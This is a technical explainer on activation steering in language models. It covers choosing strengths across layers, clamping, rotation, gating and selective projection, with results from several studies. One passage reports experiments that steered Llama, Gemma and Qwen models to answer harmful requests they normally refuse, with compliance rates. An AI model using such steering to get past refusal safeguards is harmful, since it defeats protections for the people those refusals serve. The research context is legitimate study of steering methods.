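*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) looked for the usable range of strengths at one layer. It added an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make the model keep mentioning the tower. Strengths below 5 barely changed the answers. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower, but fluency fell abruptly. Above 10, it produced output such as a long row of the letter E. The best compromise was 8.5. The stream's length in this model is roughly equal to the layer number, so it is about 15 at this layer, which makes the relative strength about 0.57.

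The usable range of strengths also depends on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at strength 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. When the model was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, but at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower.

Half the norm is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a safe default. At strength 8.5, a judge model gave the steered answers an average fluency score of 0.78 out of 2, compared with 1.55 for the unsteered model when its prompt told it to mention the tower. These results also cover only one feature in one model, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that equal changes in norm can have very different effects.

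### Dividing a total among layers

A researcher who steers several layers can choose a total change R, relative to the stream's length, and divide it among them. If k vectors of equal relative strength have an average cosine similarity of c, the strength for each is

r = R / √(k + k(k−1)c)

For a total of 0.5 over four layers, this gives:

| Average cosine of the vectors | Relative strength at each layer |
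|---|---|
| 1 (parallel) | 0.125 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0.25 |

This rule comes from arithmetic and has not been tested. It assumes that each layer passes earlier changes on unaltered and that the residual stream keeps the same length. If each layer amplifies the change by 10%, four parallel vectors at 0.125 each add up to 0.58 instead of 0.5.

The stream's growth has the opposite effect. Suppose the four layers are 11, 15, 19 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the stream's length is close to the layer number. Parallel vectors at a relative strength of 0.125 have lengths of about 1.4, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.9. They add up to 8.5, which is only 0.37 of the stream's length at layer 23.

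Measuring the total change is safer than relying on the formula. The researcher can run a fixed text through the model with and without steering, subtract the unsteered stream from the steered one just after the last steered layer, and divide the length of the difference by the length of the unsteered stream. This ratio includes the effects of the layers in between on the changes. If the ratio is too high, the researcher can lower all the strengths and measure again.

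Louapre used a search program to set a separate strength for each feature, first with two features at layers 15 and 19, then with eight across layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. The results were only marginally better than with one feature. Fluency improved, but the tower appeared slightly less in the output. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed better settings because the scores were noisy.

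### Clamping a feature

Clamping sets the amount of a feature to a fixed value instead of adding to whatever is there. If v has length 1 and the dot product h·v measures the feature, clamping to the value c changes h to

h + (c − h·v) v

With c = 4, steering adds 3v to an activation h when h·v = 1, adds nothing when h·v = 4, and subtracts 2v when h·v = 6. When an SAE is used to measure the feature, the SAE's value for that feature replaces h·v.

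Clamping prevents changes in the same direction from adding up across layers. If an activation starts at 0 and four layers each pass on what they receive unchanged, adding 4 at each layer gives 16, while clamping to 4 at each layer gives 4. Changes in different directions can still combine into a larger one. If four features at right angles to one another start at 0 and each is clamped to 4 at a different layer, the total change has length 8.

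Louapre found that clamping at 8.5 made the model mention the tower more than addition did, without reducing fluency. AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods, had found clamping less effective than addition on Gemma models. The results may differ because of the model or the concept. Clamping only requires reading the feature for each token, so it should add little computation.

Louapre also lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5 and added a mild penalty on tokens the model had already used. Repetition fell and fluency improved. But such a penalty can hide repetition, an early sign of excessive steering, so it makes sense to choose the steering strength before adding the penalty.

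### Staying within the observed range

Activation Transport, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, can be set to change only values within the range of the source examples. In the earlier example, source values of 1, 2 and 3 gave the line 2a + 2. With this limit, the map still changes 2.5 to 7, but it leaves 10 unchanged instead of changing it to 22.

Leaving values outside the range unchanged avoids extrapolating from a small sample and stops a layer from further changing a value that earlier steering has already moved out of range. However, the text that most needs steering may be the text that produces extreme values. The limit also creates a jump at the edge of the range, since the map moves 3 to 8 but leaves 3.01 unchanged.

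### Rotating the stream without changing its length

Addition usually makes the stream longer. A rotation turns it towards the steering direction and keeps its length. Let h and the steering direction d both have length 1, and let α be the cosine similarity the researcher wants between them. The rotated activation is

x = α·d + √(1 − α²)·u

where u is the part of h at right angles to d, scaled to length 1. The program then multiplies x by the stream's original length. This is called spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp.

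For the stream (3, 4, 0) and the direction (0, 0, 1), a target of α = 0.6 gives (2.4, 3.2, 3). The length is still 5, and 80% of the original content remains. Adding 3.75 units of the direction instead gives (3, 4, 3.75), with length 6.25. Normalising this to length 5 also gives (2.4, 3.2, 3), so the next layer receives the same input either way.

Addition leaves the residual stream with a larger norm, so what later layers write into it has less influence. Rotation avoids this by preserving the norm, but its main advantage in multi-layer steering is that α sets the activation's target cosine with the steering direction. If the activation still has that cosine at the next steered layer, rotating it again with the same direction and α changes nothing.

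### Choosing the least disruptive change

Many activations have the same length and the same cosine with d. Slerp picks the one nearest to the original. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that the nearest one may not be the least harmful, because a model uses some directions much more than others. Their method, COAST, looks for the x that minimises

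(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Σ is a table of how strongly activations vary together on ordinary text. The researchers estimated it from 100,000 tokens. The penalty is larger for changes along directions that the model uses heavily.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8, 0), d is (0, 0, 1) and α is 0.6, and that the penalty for changing the second number is ten times the penalty for changing the first. Slerp gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), and the penalty for changing the first two numbers is 0.12² + 10 × 0.16² = 0.27. The activation with the same length, the same cosine with d and the lowest penalty is about (0.31, 0.74, 0.6), with a penalty of 0.12. It changes the first number more than slerp does and the second number less.

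The researchers steered two places in every layer, after the normalisation steps for attention and the MLP, to make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. The table gives averages over all steering strengths, with Slerp first and COAST second. Accuracy is the mean over six small benchmarks.

| Model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
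| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 → 54.8 | 5.67 → 5.56 | 60.1 → 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 → 52.1 | 6.60 → 6.53 | 66.0 → 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 → 19.5 | 2.15 → 2.15 | 71.9 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 → 6.9 | 2.81 → 2.80 | 71.4 → 71.4 |

COAST's gains over Slerp are small, and each benchmark has only 100 questions. Its reported advantage over ordinary addition is much larger, up to 20% in accuracy at the same success rate. Most of that advantage probably comes from what COAST and Slerp have in common.

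The methods share a strict limit on the target. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the chosen α by each activation's existing cosine with the steering direction. An activation with a cosine of 0.2 can therefore end up only between −0.2 and 0.2, so steering can weaken or reverse its alignment with the direction but cannot strengthen it. An activation unrelated to the direction hardly changes. Ordinary addition had no such limit in the comparison.

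Models ran 0.9 to 4.0% slower with COAST than without steering, and at most 1.5% slower than with Slerp. COAST also needs a separate table Σ for each place it steers.

In the paper's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as the computed cost rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. This is weaker support than it seems, because the points come from two methods at increasing strengths, and almost any measure of the size of the change would rise with strength while accuracy falls.

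### Limits on predicted strengths

Some systems choose the strength separately for each message. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a description of its role and the user's message, then predicts an adjustment from −2 to 2 for each of the Big Five personality traits. A program ignores adjustments from −0.5 to 0.5, multiplies each remaining one by its trait vector, and adds the sum at a single layer.

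The upper limit matters because small changes in strength have large effects within this range. A vector for nervousness raised the nervousness score from 13 out of 100 to 46 at strength 1 and to 97 at strength 2. The lower limit keeps the program from adding several vectors that would contribute little. Since a language model predicts the strengths, the program should also clip any that fall outside the range.

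Even if the strength of each trait is limited, the total change can be large. For example, five vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other and each applied at strength 2, have a sum about 4.5 times as long as one vector at strength 1. A second limit, on the length of the sum, would prevent this. If several layers are steered, this limit would have to apply to all of them combined.

The method scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning, but this result is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the limits. The prediction requires an extra pass through the model for every message.

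### Gating the strength

Steering that reduces toxicity has nothing to correct in a recipe, yet it still disturbs the text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* therefore attaches a gate to each steered layer. Besides the jointly trained version described earlier, the paper offers a simpler one that works with existing steering vectors. A classifier at each layer learns to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. For each token, its estimate g, between 0 and 1, multiplies the change. With CAA, the stream becomes

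h + g·a·v

The gate also limits how much steering accumulates across layers. Suppose the classifiers at two layers would both give 0.9 on an unsteered token. If steering at the lower layer makes the token look less toxic, the upper classifier might give only 0.4. The two layers then add 1.3 units of the vector, compared with 2 under uniform steering. The researchers trained the classifiers on unsteered activations, so their outputs on steered ones could be unreliable, but the version trained with steering switched on performed about equally well.

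The table shows the percentage of toxic output without and with the gate. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

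So the gate gives a larger effect for the same damage. During text generation, the gate added about 5 to 6% to the running time of CAA on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2 to 6% on the 7-billion-parameter model. The researcher also has to collect the harmless sentences.

The gate protects text that doesn't need steering, but it helps much less with text that does. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model with plain CAA switched to programming code, while the gated version continued the tale. Given a sentence about a monkey eating bananas, the gated version avoided bananas but produced jumbled numbers and file names.

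The demonstration used twice the normal strength with the gate. The paper justifies higher strengths on the grounds that the maps come from averages over whole sentences, which mix toxic and harmless tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the tokens that the classifiers marked as toxic and harmless were 2.84 times as far apart as the sentence averages. A high strength makes the gate's mistakes more harmful, because a harmless token that opens the gate is steered at full strength.

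For layers where the classifier is unreliable, the paper suggests either switching the steering off or multiplying g by 2A − 1, where A is the classifier's accuracy. The multiplier is 0 at an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing, 0.5 at 75% and 1 at 100%.

### Steering only the tokens that fall short

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compares uniform addition with two methods that first measure each token's activation. It tests them on Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and is one of the few studies to steer a model well above 27 billion parameters. Both methods use a classifier that provides a direction and a boundary between, for example, honest and dishonest activations, and both leave tokens on the honest side unchanged. Target projection moves every other token to the same fixed value along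 that direction. Mirror projection reflects each of those tokens across the boundary, so it ends up as far on the honest side as it was on the dishonest side.

In this example, the boundary is at 2 and higher values mean more honesty.

| Method | Token at −1 | Token at 1.9 | Token at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform addition of 4 | 3 | 5.9 | 7 |
| Target projection to 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Mirror projection | 5 | 2.1 | 3 |

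Uniform addition makes the largest total change to tokens that didn't need changing. Target projection changes a token at 1.9 very differently from one at 2.1, a jump that mirror projection avoids.

In the main tests, a malicious prompt told the model to hide its mistakes or to dismiss people in distress, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B at each method's best setting.

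| | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Uniform addition | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

In single answers, selective steering did not improve coherence when the trait was honesty. When the trait was compassion, it raised coherence by 4 to 8 points, but the trait was slightly weaker. The advantage was clearer on the three general benchmarks, where uniform addition lowered every score and mirror projection preserved the scores best. It was also clearer in ten-turn conversations about distress, where the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform addition and stayed level under mirror projection.

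Target projection harmed general ability in one case, when it steered Llama toward honesty. Many tokens in ordinary questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method steered them although they had nothing to do with lying. A selective method therefore needs a boundary that also works on text unlike its training examples.

The steering was also strong, with the best honesty target 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. Steering fewer tokens was no substitute for lowering the strength. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer and not the prompt, honesty reached just 38 to 42, while coherence rose by about 2 points.

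The calculation for each token is simple, but the researchers steered every layer separately to find the best one. With several steered layers, a token that is moved past the boundary at the lowest steered layer should need no further change, provided the shift persists until the next steered layer.

### Checking the steered model

The researcher should vary strength and the number of layers together, because a strength that is safe when steering one layer may be too high when steering four. Testing five relative strengths and four layer counts, with 50 prompts for each combination, requires 1,000 answers. The results show whether the effects of steering accumulate across layers and how close the chosen setting is to one where the output breaks down. Since prompts fail at different strengths, the share of failed answers for each combination matters as much as the average.

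With only a few answers per setting, the grid can reveal only large differences. By Louapre's formula, a difference between two groups of n answers is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.96·√(2/n) standard deviations, which is 0.39 for 50 answers per group and 0.14 for 400. It makes sense to rule out bad settings with the small sample, then test the best few on several hundred new prompts. Counting repeated three-word sequences can speed up the screening, since this count had a correlation of −0.90 with the judge's fluency score in Louapre's sweep.

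Steering with random vectors of equal length also tests whether the behaviour changes only because steering disturbs the model. If random vectors reduce toxicity as much as the steering vectors do, the choice of direction contributed nothing. When several layers are steered, the random vectors should also have the same angles between them as the steering vectors. Otherwise, their sum will usually be shorter than the sum of well-aligned steering vectors. Applying the same random rotation to every steering vector preserves both the lengths and the angles.

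Fluency and behaviour need separate scores, because otherwise broken text can be counted as a success. Averaging each score across answers can still mislead. At strength 8.5, Louapre's steered model averaged 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is 1.0, which suggests a passable answer. But when Louapre computed the harmonic mean for each answer, which is zero if any score is zero, the average was only 0.44, so many answers must have scored zero on at least one measure.

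Automatic scores still miss some failures, such as placeholder text or a fluent answer to the wrong question, so someone has to read samples from every promising cell. Reading them also exposes the judge's errors. For example, Louapre's judge sometimes did not count a mention of Paris or a large metal structure as a reference to the Eiffel Tower.

Testing the steered model on harmless prompts and unrelated benchmarks shows whether steering damages text that needs no correction, as the honesty boundary did on Llama. At least one benchmark should require written answers, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely reflected the incoherence that Izawa and colleagues saw.

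Finally, the researcher should repeat the tests on the longest outputs that users will see, including conversations of many turns, because short answers can end before repetition builds up. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation goes on, so the researcher should run the same conversations without steering to measure how much of the increase comes from the steering.
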